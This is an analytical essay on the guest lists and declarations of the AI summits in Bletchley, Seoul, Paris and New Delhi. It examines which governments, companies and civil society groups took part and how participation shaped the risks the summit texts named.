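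Both the number of supporters and the balance among them changed in New Delhi. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), as India's foreign ministry publishes it, now has the support of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list reflects India's ties as clearly as the earlier lists reflected Britain's and France's. Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka are neighbours, and Fiji, Guyana, Mauritius, Suriname and Trinidad and Tobago have large populations of Indian descent. Pakistan, India's main regional rival, has endorsed none of the texts in the summit series.

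The gaps are widest in Africa, where 12 of the continent's 54 UN members endorsed the declaration. Nigeria, which backed the main text at all three earlier summits, did not sign, and neither did South Africa, which signed in Paris. No Central African country signed. In South-East Asia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam did not sign. Fiji is the only signatory among the 14 Pacific states that Okolo and Raji count as part of the Global Majority. Many of these countries have little AI policy yet, though Fiji plans a national framework by 2027 and Papua New Guinea is drafting one.

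Some of the missing governments may have attended without signing. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) put participation at about 118 countries, which would leave nearly 30 that attended but have not endorsed the declaration.

African governments sign AI declarations in large numbers when the summit is their own. In April 2025 Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali with the World Economic Forum, drawing more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the resulting Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which came with a proposal for a $60 billion investment fund. Low interest in AI therefore cannot explain Africa's small share in New Delhi, but distance, cost and the content of the text might.

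Europe was also due to send more leaders than the Global South. The High Commission of India, Colombo, published the start of an official list of leaders due to attend, and the fuller versions in India TV's *From French President Macron to UAE Crown Prince* (2026) and Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) bring it to 20. Eleven were European and eight were from the Global South, including the presidents of Brazil and Sri Lanka and the prime ministers of Bhutan and Kazakhstan. The two African leaders were the prime minister of Mauritius and the vice-president of Seychelles, island states with fewer than 1.5 million people between them. According to Business Today, ministers from more than 45 countries were also expected, so many governments that were not sending a leader would still be represented at a senior level.

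### Attending and shaping

Okolo and Raji argue that head counts like these measure the wrong thing. They use the term "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose people have been treated as ethnic minorities, a group that overlaps heavily with the Global South. In their view, a government is included only if it plays "a significant role in the origination" of the work, which means more than sitting on the sidelines of a meeting or signing an agreement that others have already drafted.

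They find a "glaring absence" of Global Majority leadership in the summits that Britain, South Korea and France hosted. The record from Bletchley supports them, since no minister from the Global South chaired a roundtable on the first day and Britain had set the objectives in advance. Setting the objectives in advance excluded nearly all the rich countries too, but most of them had already worked on AI rules together at the G7 or the OECD, an advantage that most of the Global South lacked.

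Okolo and Raji, writing before the New Delhi summit, saw India's turn as host as a positive sign. India drew up the agenda there, but that may not amount to inclusion for Gambia or Guatemala, which were guests in New Delhi much as Kenya had been at Bletchley.

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that the Council's secretariat circulated to the member states as a matter of routine on 10 February, nine days before the leaders' plenary. It is marked "revised", so there had been at least one earlier version. The adopted declaration differs from it only in small corrections to the language. The draft has only the letters A, B and C where the signatories would be listed.

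India had settled the wording before it knew who would sign. The day's delay in releasing the declaration changed the text little, if at all. European governments had more than a week to read it and could discuss it in a standing working party of officials. It is unclear when governments outside Europe received their copies, or what changes anyone had asked India to make to the earlier version.

IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined in the three days after the summit closed, when the text could no longer be changed. Of the New Delhi signatories, they come closest to the late signing that Okolo and Raji criticise. However, they may have commented on earlier drafts and signed late because a ministry at home was slow to approve the declaration.

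Money and staff affect a government's influence at least as much as the date of its invitation. India set up seven working groups, and the declaration refers to about ten charters, platforms, guidelines and playbooks. A ministry with two or three people working on AI could not have followed all of that, even if it had received every draft. Okolo and Raji propose that Global Majority governments create dedicated funds for travel, research and policy work. This would give those governments control of the money, but the countries least able to afford it would have to pay. They also recommend training officials and setting up regional centres in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, so that less of the discussion takes place in London or Paris.

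### The case for a short list

A host who wants a short list can point out that very few countries could change how a frontier model works, and that most governments have nothing to test if the summit is about testing the most capable models. China holds about 70 per cent of the world's AI patents and the United States 14 per cent, according to Okolo and Raji's own figures, and almost half of all data centres are American.

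But that argument would justify inviting only perhaps five or six countries. It does not explain why Australia and Italy, which had no more frontier AI companies than Kenya did, were among the ten countries at the leaders' session in Seoul. They were included more because of their alliances than because of their AI capability.

There is better evidence that small groups act faster. The network of safety institutes grew out of the small leaders' sessions at Bletchley and Seoul. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced institutes, and counted this growth among the summit's substantive results. CSIS also saw some merit in the criticism that adding topics besides safety had diluted what made Bletchley distinctive. CSIS was discussing the agenda rather than the guests, but a host with more guests will usually have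 to cover more topics.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas makes a related case in a book on global AI governance. Chesterman (2026) reviews the book in *Architecture Without an Architect* and describes Maas's idea that small, informal groups of like-minded participants can settle norms that later become the basis of wider cooperation. The drawback is that the rules may fragment along the way. Chesterman also doubts there is enough time, because such norms spread more slowly than AI.

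Inviting many governments need not slow a summit down if the text requires very little of them, as India's did. Fortune found the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, and reported mixed feelings among people who had hoped middle powers would gain a real say over AI. Bletchley's declaration was not binding either, but the British had a narrower subject and fewer governments to satisfy.

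The argument about candour is the hardest to check because the talks are private. Ministers may plausibly speak more freely among ten people than among a hundred, but that is a reason to keep a session small and gives little basis for choosing who attends. The security concerns that led Britain to keep China out of the safety testing talks hardly apply to Rwanda or Chile. Kenya later joined the safety institutes' network with no apparent harm to the network's work.

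### The case for a long list

The usual argument for inviting more governments is legitimacy. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, were party to all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI, while a hundred states were party to none. He discloses that he was principal researcher for the UN advisory body that produced the estimate, but the membership lists are public and anyone can repeat the count. For many of those hundred states, an AI summit would be a first chance to take part. China had made the same point on behalf of developing countries from the stage at Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* found experts and civil society groups still asking who the summits were including.

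Supporters of a long list also expect governments to comply more readily with rules they have helped to write. Their compliance matters because companies can move from countries with strict rules to more permissive ones, as Chesterman warns. This risk is modest for frontier models today, because training them takes so much computing power and so many specialists, but it would grow if the computing power became more widely available.

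The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights counts against the theory that countries will comply with rules they helped draft. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating it, but according to Okolo and Raji, neither they nor any other Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. The five may yet join, since signing a treaty is a much bigger step than endorsing a summit declaration, but a summit host should not assume that countries will commit to a text because they were consulted on it.

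Inviting many countries does not guarantee that they will agree. In September 2024 Seoul hosted a different summit, on military uses of AI, which Kenya co-hosted. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that 96 countries attended and 61 signed the final document, while about 30, including China, did not. Weapons are more divisive than most subjects at the AI summits, and India's summit, which had a vaguer text, got roughly three-quarters of its participants to sign. Still, Kenya's role shows that an African government could help run a summit on a sensitive use of AI, four months after Britain had left Kenya off the published list for the other Seoul meeting.

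Knowledge of local harms is a stronger reason to invite more countries, because a host cannot get it from the frontier companies. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, as Okolo and Raji summarise it, sorts the risks of AI into four groups: flaws in the systems themselves, such as bias; structural effects, such as unemployment and unequal access; damage to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge; and environmental risks. The environmental risks include electronic waste and the strain data centres put on water supplies, which matter on a continent that already has pollution from mining and oil. Delegates from only the ten countries in the leaders' session might have thought of unemployment and bias, but probably not of the loss of indigenous knowledge.

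Local knowledge can also improve the technical work that short invitation lists are meant to protect. In their Seoul statement, ministers called for testing methods that take account of "cultural and linguistic diversity across the globe". A safety test written in English may not reveal that a model gives dangerous answers in Swahili or Tagalog, and speakers of those languages are best placed to find out. No record shows which government asked for the phrase, and South Korea and Japan had the same interest in it as governments of the Global South.

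Britain and South Korea tried to combine a short guest list with a long one by running a small session alongside a larger one. This arrangement is reasonable for exchanging test results, since trust matters and few countries have results to exchange. It is much harder to defend for deciding which harms count, because every country has some experience of those harms and the Global South was only ever in the larger session. Even a government admitted to the smaller session gains limited influence because, as Chesterman points out, a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards.

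## Which companies and civil society groups were invited

Britain's guest list for Bletchley Park included 120 organisations. Forty were companies or industry bodies, and none was a trade union. Attendance at the summits has since grown from about 100 people to a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi. Few of the additional attendees could influence the summit texts, and companies have generally had more access to ministers and leaders than civil society groups.

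### The Bletchley list

Besides governments and multilateral organisations, the UK government listed 40 industry bodies and 46 guests under the heading "academia and civil society". Most of the 46 are universities or research bodies, such as the University of Oxford, but the heading also covers groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. The table separates academia from civil society, both for this list and for the shorter one that Britain published for Seoul.

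| Type of organisation | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |
| Universities and their departments | 17 | 2 |
| Research institutes and academies | 9 | 2 |
| Think tanks, campaign groups and other non-profits | 18 | 5 |
| Public bodies | 2 | 0 |
| Trade unions | 0 | 0 |

Some entries could go in a different row. Cohere for AI is counted here as a research institute, but it was the research arm of Cohere, which is on the industry list. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, one of the 18 non-profits. The two public bodies are the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Matt Clifford chaired.

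Even 18 is a generous count of civil society groups, because it includes big policy institutes such as Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and RAND. At least seven of the 18, including the Centre for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, work on extreme risks from AI or fund people who do. Perhaps half a dozen are known mainly for their work on rights or present-day harms.

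The few civil society groups invited included some of the industry's sharper critics. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argues that a handful of technology companies have too much power. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, showed that commercial facial-analysis software had its highest error rates on darker-skinned women. The rights group ARTICLE 19 called the guest list "far from inclusive" and linked the careful selection to the British government's use of surveillance technology. The list was narrow, but the invitation to Buolamwini's organisation makes it unlikely that the government was trying to avoid criticism of facial recognition.

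### Why about 100 guests

About a month before the summit, Clifford explained on X why attendance was capped. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he said Bletchley Park was a small venue and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting. He expected attendees to be split roughly between cabinet ministers, chief executives of AI companies, academics and international civil society.

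Clifford also said that only companies "building the most powerful models" would attend, which disappointed many start-ups and investors. Tech Monitor quotes him rejecting the suspicion that the big companies were trying to shut out smaller competitors. He said the aim was to put more scrutiny on companies with potentially dangerous systems and leave those with a narrower focus free to innovate.

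Britain also invited companies that were not building the most powerful general-purpose models, including Sony, the software company Salesforce, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, and Palantir and Helsing, which sell AI to armed forces. Only ten companies on the list later joined the statement on safety testing. Some of the others had relevant knowledge, especially the chip designers and security firms. Limiting the summit to frontier developers would have been a reasonable argument for leaving out trade unions, but it can't explain their absence when these other companies were invited.

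UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 20 of the 40 industry bodies as American. Thirty-four of the 40 were technology companies. Of those, 18 were large, established firms and 16 were start-ups or growing companies, mostly older and larger ones. The American share is unsurprising because most frontier developers were American. The preference for established firms, however, fits the complaint about incumbents pulling up the drawbridge.

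The split was also less even than Clifford had suggested. Industry made up a third of the organisations on the list and non-profits 15 per cent. Nobody has published how many people each organisation sent. There were 120 organisations for about 100 places, so either attendance exceeded the cap or some guests represented more than one organisation.

Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, told Tech Monitor that the summit risked becoming a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry". He doubted that governments and developers knew enough to identify the harms without the people affected. Ekaterina Almasque, an investor in technology start-ups, thought regulators would miss out on the experience of smaller companies. They wanted different groups added to the guest list, and the host could not have satisfied both with only 100 places.

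### The open letter of 30 October 2023

Two days before the summit, more than 100 signatories told Rishi Sunak in a letter that the event was "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn's announcement, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, describes the signatories both as more than 100 civil society organisations and as more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners". The second description is safer, because individual academics and members of the House of Lords also signed, according to Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* (2023).

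The letter carried weight mainly because unions signed it. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists the American federation AFL-CIO, with 12.5 million members, the European Trade Union Confederation, with 45 million, and the International Trade Union Confederation, with 191 million. These figures overlap because national federations belong to the international one, but few other bodies could claim to speak for so many people whose jobs AI might change. The human rights groups Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Access Now also signed, as did Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the government's AI Council.

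The letter first complained that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI", and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". It then listed harms those people could have described, including dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and discredited forms of predictive policing. It also said small businesses and artists were losing ground to a few large technology companies. The signatories wanted affected communities to have an "equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed.

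AI Now and Mozilla appear on both the guest list and the list of signatories. Britain had invited both, so their signatures support the narrower complaint that inviting a few critics was no substitute for broad representation. The guest list fully supports the claim about workers, but it supports the claim about affected communities less well, since one guest, the Algorithmic Justice League, works on behalf of people harmed by biased systems.

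The letter came too late to change the main text. On 19 October, Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report that attendees already had a draft communiqué and officials were working on the final wording. The report leaves unclear whether those attendees included companies or only governments. The signatories seem to have understood that they were too late, because on 31 October the organisations behind the letter spoke at their own forum at the Wellcome Collection in London.

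### The government's answer

The UK government does not appear to have replied directly to the letter. The closest it came was an account of its consultations, which it updated the day after the letter came out. In it, the government acknowledged that "attendance at the Summit itself is limited" and described 24 events held to gather other views. Ministers attended most of them, and hundreds of people and organisations took part.

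Officials heard much of what was in the letter. Participants raised bias, deepfakes, job losses, financial crime and the risks of monopoly power. Some argued that the government should study how AI systems affect society as well as how they perform technically. The government said these views had helped shape the discussions at Bletchley Park.

The consultations had two weaknesses as a substitute for attendance. By the government's account, it invited these views after publishing the summit's five objectives, so participants could not choose the subjects they commented on. The account also gives no example of anything that changed as a result. It includes a disclaimer that its summary is neither government policy nor a consensus, which is normal for such a document but leaves nobody responsible for acting on the summary.

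The government also chose a narrow range of partners. Two of the six, techUK and the Founders Forum, were business networks, and none was a union or rights group.

Companies also had earlier and more direct access through the talks that Jonathan Black and Clifford began in September. According to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a range of civil society groups had a roundtable with Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. Donelan outranked Black and Clifford, but they were the sherpas negotiating the agenda and the declaration. Companies were therefore talking to people who could change the wording, though this does not prove that they influenced it.

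### Seoul and the companies' promises

Both groups shrank at Seoul, civil society more than industry. The UK government listed 18 companies and industry bodies and nine guests under "academia and civil society". Five were non-profits: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Humane Intelligence. AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League are not on the list. The list omits several governments that signed the ministers' statement, so it may omit other guests too.

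At Seoul, companies had their own text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announced that 16 developers had agreed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI.

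Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company would explain how it measured severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that level. If no measures could keep a model below it, the company would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The list of signatories differed from the guest list. Zhipu, the only Chinese signatory, does not appear on the guest list, and neither does Inflection. Tencent attended but did not sign. Companies evidently did not need to attend to make the promise, which was useful for bringing in a Chinese developer at a summit where China's government signed nothing.

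Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened: Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. In December, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that 12 companies had published safety policies. The 12 did not include any of the three Chinese signatories. They also did not include Mistral, the best-known developer in France, the host country, so it had missed the deadline set for the Paris summit. Nvidia had published by then, although METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* had earlier listed it as yet to do so.

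The commitments are the clearest example in the summit series of guests controlling what a text said. Companies set their own thresholds, taking advice from governments and other trusted bodies "as appropriate". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI still expected the commitments to help the public judge whether a company was doing enough, and Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data told Computer Weekly that voluntary rules were a classic way for powerful industries to put off mandatory ones. Companies had to be involved because only those able to release a dangerous model can promise not to, but that does not explain why they alone should decide what counted as dangerous.

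Fourteen South Korean and international companies signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which was separate from the safety commitments that some of them also made. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024*, civil society and academic figures joined discussions of the pledge, separately from the governments. Executives from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung joined the leaders' session.

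Companies also attended the ministers' session. Japan's account, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), names ten, including Tencent, and mentions "many others from academia and civil society" without naming any. It also lists China among the governments present, which the British list had left unclear.

Six South Korean groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, had complained the day before the summit. In Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they said that the organisers had not even invited organisations critical of the South Korean government's AI policy, and that the official website did not properly explain how the summit would work or which groups would attend. Britain's list supports the second complaint,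 because the surviving version dates from 13 June, three weeks after the summit ended.

Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Computer Weekly that the Seoul summit had not necessarily remedied the lack of union and civil society representation at Bletchley. His institute had been invited to both summits, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as disappointment at being left out.

### Paris

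France wanted a much larger event. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. CSIS thought the size made agreement harder but helped France attract investment.

The preparations gave civil society its best formal access so far. A working group on AI governance met for seven months with members from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. For once, civil society groups outnumbered companies. The *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who chaired the group, describes its main product, a review of existing governance initiatives. The chairs decided not to publish the review because it relied on what each organisation had reported about itself, which they had neither the means nor the authority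 to check. The group also discussed how to make different countries' standards work together, but reached no conclusion.

This was real participation, but in a different document from the one governments signed. DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (Konstantinos Komaitis, 2025) reported that the summit's final statement came from governments alone. It added that civil society organisations had found it extremely difficult to get tickets, and that governments met behind closed doors on the second day.

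The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a draft of the Paris statement that EU officials circulated before the summit. Its first sentence says that participants "from XX countries", including representatives of civil society, had gathered in Paris. The drafters had written in civil society's attendance before they filled in the number of countries. The final version published by the Prime Minister of Canada replaces "XX" with "over 100" and keeps the reference to civil society.

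The programme also separated the groups. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists an open forum on 10 February for governments, companies, researchers, artists and civil society. The heads of state met on 11 February, and the ministry announced more than 100 side events for the same day. That morning Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, and six other groups held an official side event on "empowering civil society" at a law firm in the 8th arrondissement, according to Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI Governance*. Companies also spent much of the day away from the leaders, at a Business Day at Station F, a large start-up campus.

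A few days earlier, Renaissance Numérique (2025) had complained that organisers usually consulted civil society only after making their decisions, in a "tick-the-box manner". But it thought the public consultation before the summit had shown that asking for views was useful.

### New Delhi

India opened its summit to the public. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. These figures are not directly comparable, because Bletchley's 100 were admitted to the talks, while most of India's 600,000 visited a week-long event with exhibition halls and hundreds of panels. An opinion article in the Deccan Herald, *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, alleged that organisers had brought in students to raise the numbers.

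Open attendance was still an improvement for researchers and campaigners, because people who would never have been invited to Bletchley could hear ministers and developers speak. India accredited events by outside groups before and during the summit and put some civil society sessions on the main agenda. On 17 February, a research centre at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, rights groups, investors and academics, held a meeting on AI governance that more than 400 people attended.

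Access narrowed on 19 February, when Narendra Modi addressed the summit in front of heads of state and company executives. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), who organised the 17 February meeting, write in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society was not permitted to attend that day. Alanoca and Okolo also report the exclusion, and the *Deccan Herald* reported that most attendees could not get in. All three accounts are critical, and security around so many leaders would have been tight anyway. But Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among the executives at the summit, and Modi posed on stage holding hands with a row of company chiefs.

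Alondra Nelson, who had directed science policy in the Biden White House, praised the open admission but pointed out this contradiction. She spoke on a panel that the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. She also noted that the dates clashed with the start of Ramadan and the Lunar New Year.

Hickok and colleagues call the general pattern a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil society to speak on more and more panels but still exclude it from agenda-setting and decisions. Hickok and colleagues run events of this kind and have an interest in greater access, but the timing of the declaration supports their claim. An almost final draft was circulating among EU governments on 10 February, six days before the summit opened to the public.

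Alanoca and Okolo point out that by then AI safety researchers were also relying on events outside the main programme. Many of the non-profit guests at Bletchley had come from the AI safety field, but this early access did not guarantee a place when a later host had different priorities.

Some groups wondered whether to attend. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) set out the case against attending in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay published on AI Now's website a month before the event. They thought that national and local campaigns were more likely to restrain the industry, and that a summit could make voluntary promises look like progress. But they also thought campaigners could use India's themes of inclusion and wider access to challenge the industry's definitions.

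Companies have usually had seats near the leaders at the summits, whichever day the leaders met. Deshmukh and colleagues say that the second day of each summit has "consistently" been reserved for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society guests. That describes Bletchley well, but at Seoul the leaders and company executives met on the first day, and the ministers' session on the second day included academics and civil society.

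### Telling attendance from influence

A public fair can bring hundreds of thousands of people to a summit without involving any of them in drafting its text. Officials write the text over several weeks, by email and in meetings with other governments, and have nearly finished when the fair opens. Visitors may learn a great deal, meet useful people and get a campaign into the newspapers, but they have no draft to comment on and usually nobody to send comments to.

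A summit's programme gives some clues about who was included in the negotiations, and the most useful is which session is supposed to produce an agreement. At Bletchley, the official programme described Donelan's meeting with her "international counterparts" in those terms, and in Paris the ministry described 11 February as a summit of heads of state. A group whose only session is a "side event", a "satellite event" or an exhibition stand is outside that meeting, even if the host has approved its event. The Paris Peace Forum's *The Summit*, for example, describes bringing 50 "AI for good" projects to the Grand Palais, where the leaders were also due to meet, but exhibiting there was not part of the negotiations.

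The type of pass also matters, because a badge for the week may not cover the day the leaders attend, as visitors to New Delhi discovered. If civil society groups first appear in the programme in the week of the summit, they were almost certainly invited too late to affect the wording of any summit statement.

It is better to look for a working group that meets months before the summit, has named members and is allowed to comment on the text. The Paris groups met early and had named members, but apparently could not comment on the text. India's may have come closer, judging by Liang Zheng's recommendations on the final documents.

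A host can share the draft declaration before the summit ends and still let only governments decide the final wording. Governments have a reason to keep that decision, since they sign the declaration and answer for it at home, and a rights group that helped write it might find it awkward to criticise. In Paris, the public saw the statement early only because someone leaked it.

A group has to compare its advice with the final text to judge whether the drafters accepted its comments, because even a good programme cannot show this. The Future Society, a non-profit that helped gather views before the Paris summit, could make the comparison for one item. Its director, Nick Moës, told Transformer's *Leaked* that a planned observatory on AI's energy use matched recommendations his organisation had received. The French government may have wanted the observatory anyway, but most groups at these summits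 have not been able to point to even a match like this.

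## How the guest list affected which risks could be agreed

None of the six main texts from the AI summits mentions state surveillance, including those China did not agree to, so China's presence at Bletchley Park is a poor explanation for the omission. The guest list probably affected some of the wording, but each host's agenda and the change of American government in January 2025 explain more of the differences between the texts.

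These differences are mostly about risk framing, meaning the choice of which AI harms to treat as the problem. Warnings about biological weapons and about unequal access to computing power both concern AI risk, but officials would need to do quite different things in response to each.

### Four possible effects

A host might drop a subject so that a reluctant government will come or sign. If Britain dropped surveillance to suit China, the subject should appear in texts that China did not join. Governments might also write a text only for those who accept it, and that text should be blunter about the dangers than one meant for everybody. A longer guest list might add concerns that a small group would miss, so the range of harms covered should grow with the number of guests. If a host leaves a group out, nobody may press that group's concerns, so a summit without trade unions, for example,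 would probably produce texts that omit harms to workers.

Four summits are too few to test well how the guest list affected which risks could be agreed. Each had a different main host, and both the United States and Britain changed government between Seoul and Paris, so any difference between the Bletchley and New Delhi texts has several possible causes. The fairest comparisons are within a single summit. Bletchley and Seoul each produced texts on consecutive days, with the same governments in power but different signatories. But the sessions had different purposes, and a statement on testing would differ from a general declaration even if the same countries had signed both.

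| Text | Parties | Risks named | Risks absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | Misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation, bias, privacy | State surveillance, military use, job losses, AI's energy use |
| Safety testing statement, Bletchley, 2023 | 10 like-minded countries, the EU and 10 companies | National security, public safety and "societal harms", without examples | State surveillance, biological weapons, loss of control, disinformation, bias |
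| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | Digital divides; general promises to protect privacy and democratic values | State surveillance, biological weapons, loss of control, disinformation, job losses |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight, self-replication, privacy, energy use | State surveillance, disinformation, bias, job losses |
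| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union's commission, including China but not the United States or Britain | Unequal access, market concentration, effects on work, energy use, information integrity | State surveillance, biological weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including China, the United States and Britain | Unequal access, demand for energy and natural resources | State surveillance, biological weapons, loss of control, disinformation, bias, job losses |

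Participants discussed risks and proposals that are not in the declaration, because negotiators had settled its text before the participants met. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they talked about election interference, monopolies and, briefly, military uses of AI, and disagreed about which risks should come first. Some suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. According to the UK government's notes, one first-day roundtable considered "a pause in some aspects of frontier AI development".

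The summits seem to have excluded military uses of AI throughout. A footnote in the draft Paris statement, which the Council of the EU circulated on 7 February 2025, limits the text to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The hosts left out a contentious subject, but there is no sign that they did so for any one guest, and the armed forces of the United States and its allies use AI too.

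### Bradford's prediction about surveillance

Anu Bradford, the law professor who had called China's invitation the biggest decision facing British officials, wrote in Project Syndicate in September 2023 that China's presence "would inevitably change the agenda". She predicted that the summit would no longer be able to address governments' use of AI for domestic surveillance, or any other controversial issue that concerned democratic governments. She did not consider this a decisive reason to exclude China, because she thought a global approach without China would have little impact.

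She was right about surveillance at Bletchley. The declaration, as published by the UK government, includes privacy, data protection and human rights among the matters that governments need to address. It does not mention surveillance, which can violate all of them.

The next day's statement on safety testing, which China did not join, does not mention surveillance either, nor does it mention human rights. It is a weak test of the prediction, though, because it covers testing the most advanced models before release, and much state surveillance relies on narrower systems such as facial recognition.

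The leaders' text from Seoul is a better test. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) covers AI in general and commits ten like-minded countries and the EU to protecting democratic values, fundamental freedoms and privacy. China had no say in the text, and a sentence about surveillance would have fitted easily, but the leaders did not include one.

The ministers' statement the following day has the same gap, but it is weaker evidence of China's influence. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government's press release from the end of the summit, records that China attended in person and joined that day's discussions on safety. China did not sign the statement, but it may have commented on it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did sign, and they might have objected to a passage on surveillance themselves.

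Bradford's prediction came true, but probably not for the reason she gave. Democratic governments had their own reasons to avoid the subject. Their police and security services use surveillance technology, and campaigners had raised biometric surveillance in an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, before Bletchley. Democracies could also discuss the subject elsewhere. The chair's summary records that Britain "and other nations" welcomed the treaty on AI, human rights and democracy that the Council of Europe was then negotiating. Britain had said from the start that it would leave several kinds of harm to other forums.

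A defender of the prediction could reply that Bletchley set the pattern for later summits. If Britain kept surveillance out in 2023 because it wanted China to come, officials drafting the Seoul texts may have kept the same list of subjects. But the Seoul leaders added democratic values, so they were willing to go beyond the Bletchley wording.

Her wider prediction about other controversial issues was only partly right. On the first day, when China was publicly taking part, a roundtable chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University concluded that AI's effects on society were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The published notes do not show whether a Chinese delegate was in the group, and nobody had to sign its conclusions. But China's presence at the summit did not stop the group from discussing democracy or Britain from publishing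 the result.

According to the UK government's notes on the second day's roundtables, ministers worried about disinformation and deepfakes in the coming year's elections. Surveillance does not appear in the notes. The sessions were closed and the notes are short, so someone may have raised it, but the organisers did not count it among the main points.

The Bletchley Declaration refers to human rights but not to democracy. Of the six texts, only the Seoul leaders' declaration promises to protect democratic values, and it is one of the two that only like-minded countries signed. This is the clearest match between a guest list and the wording of a text, but it rests on a single phrase, which the other like-minded text, on safety testing, does not include. The match also has as much to do with other governments as with China, since the Seoul ministers left the phrase out of a statement that China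 did not sign but two Gulf monarchies did.

### What the smaller groups agreed

The small groups agreed on more practical work than the large ones, but they did not name more dangers. In the testing statement published by the UK government, the leaders promised to share test results and develop common methods, but described the risks only as "national security, safety and societal risks". A day earlier, 28 countries, including China, had named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

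The same thing happened at Seoul. The leaders of the like-minded group referred to a "broad range of risks" without describing any of them. Their ministers, joined by those of 17 other countries, then gave the most detailed account of severe risk in the summit series.

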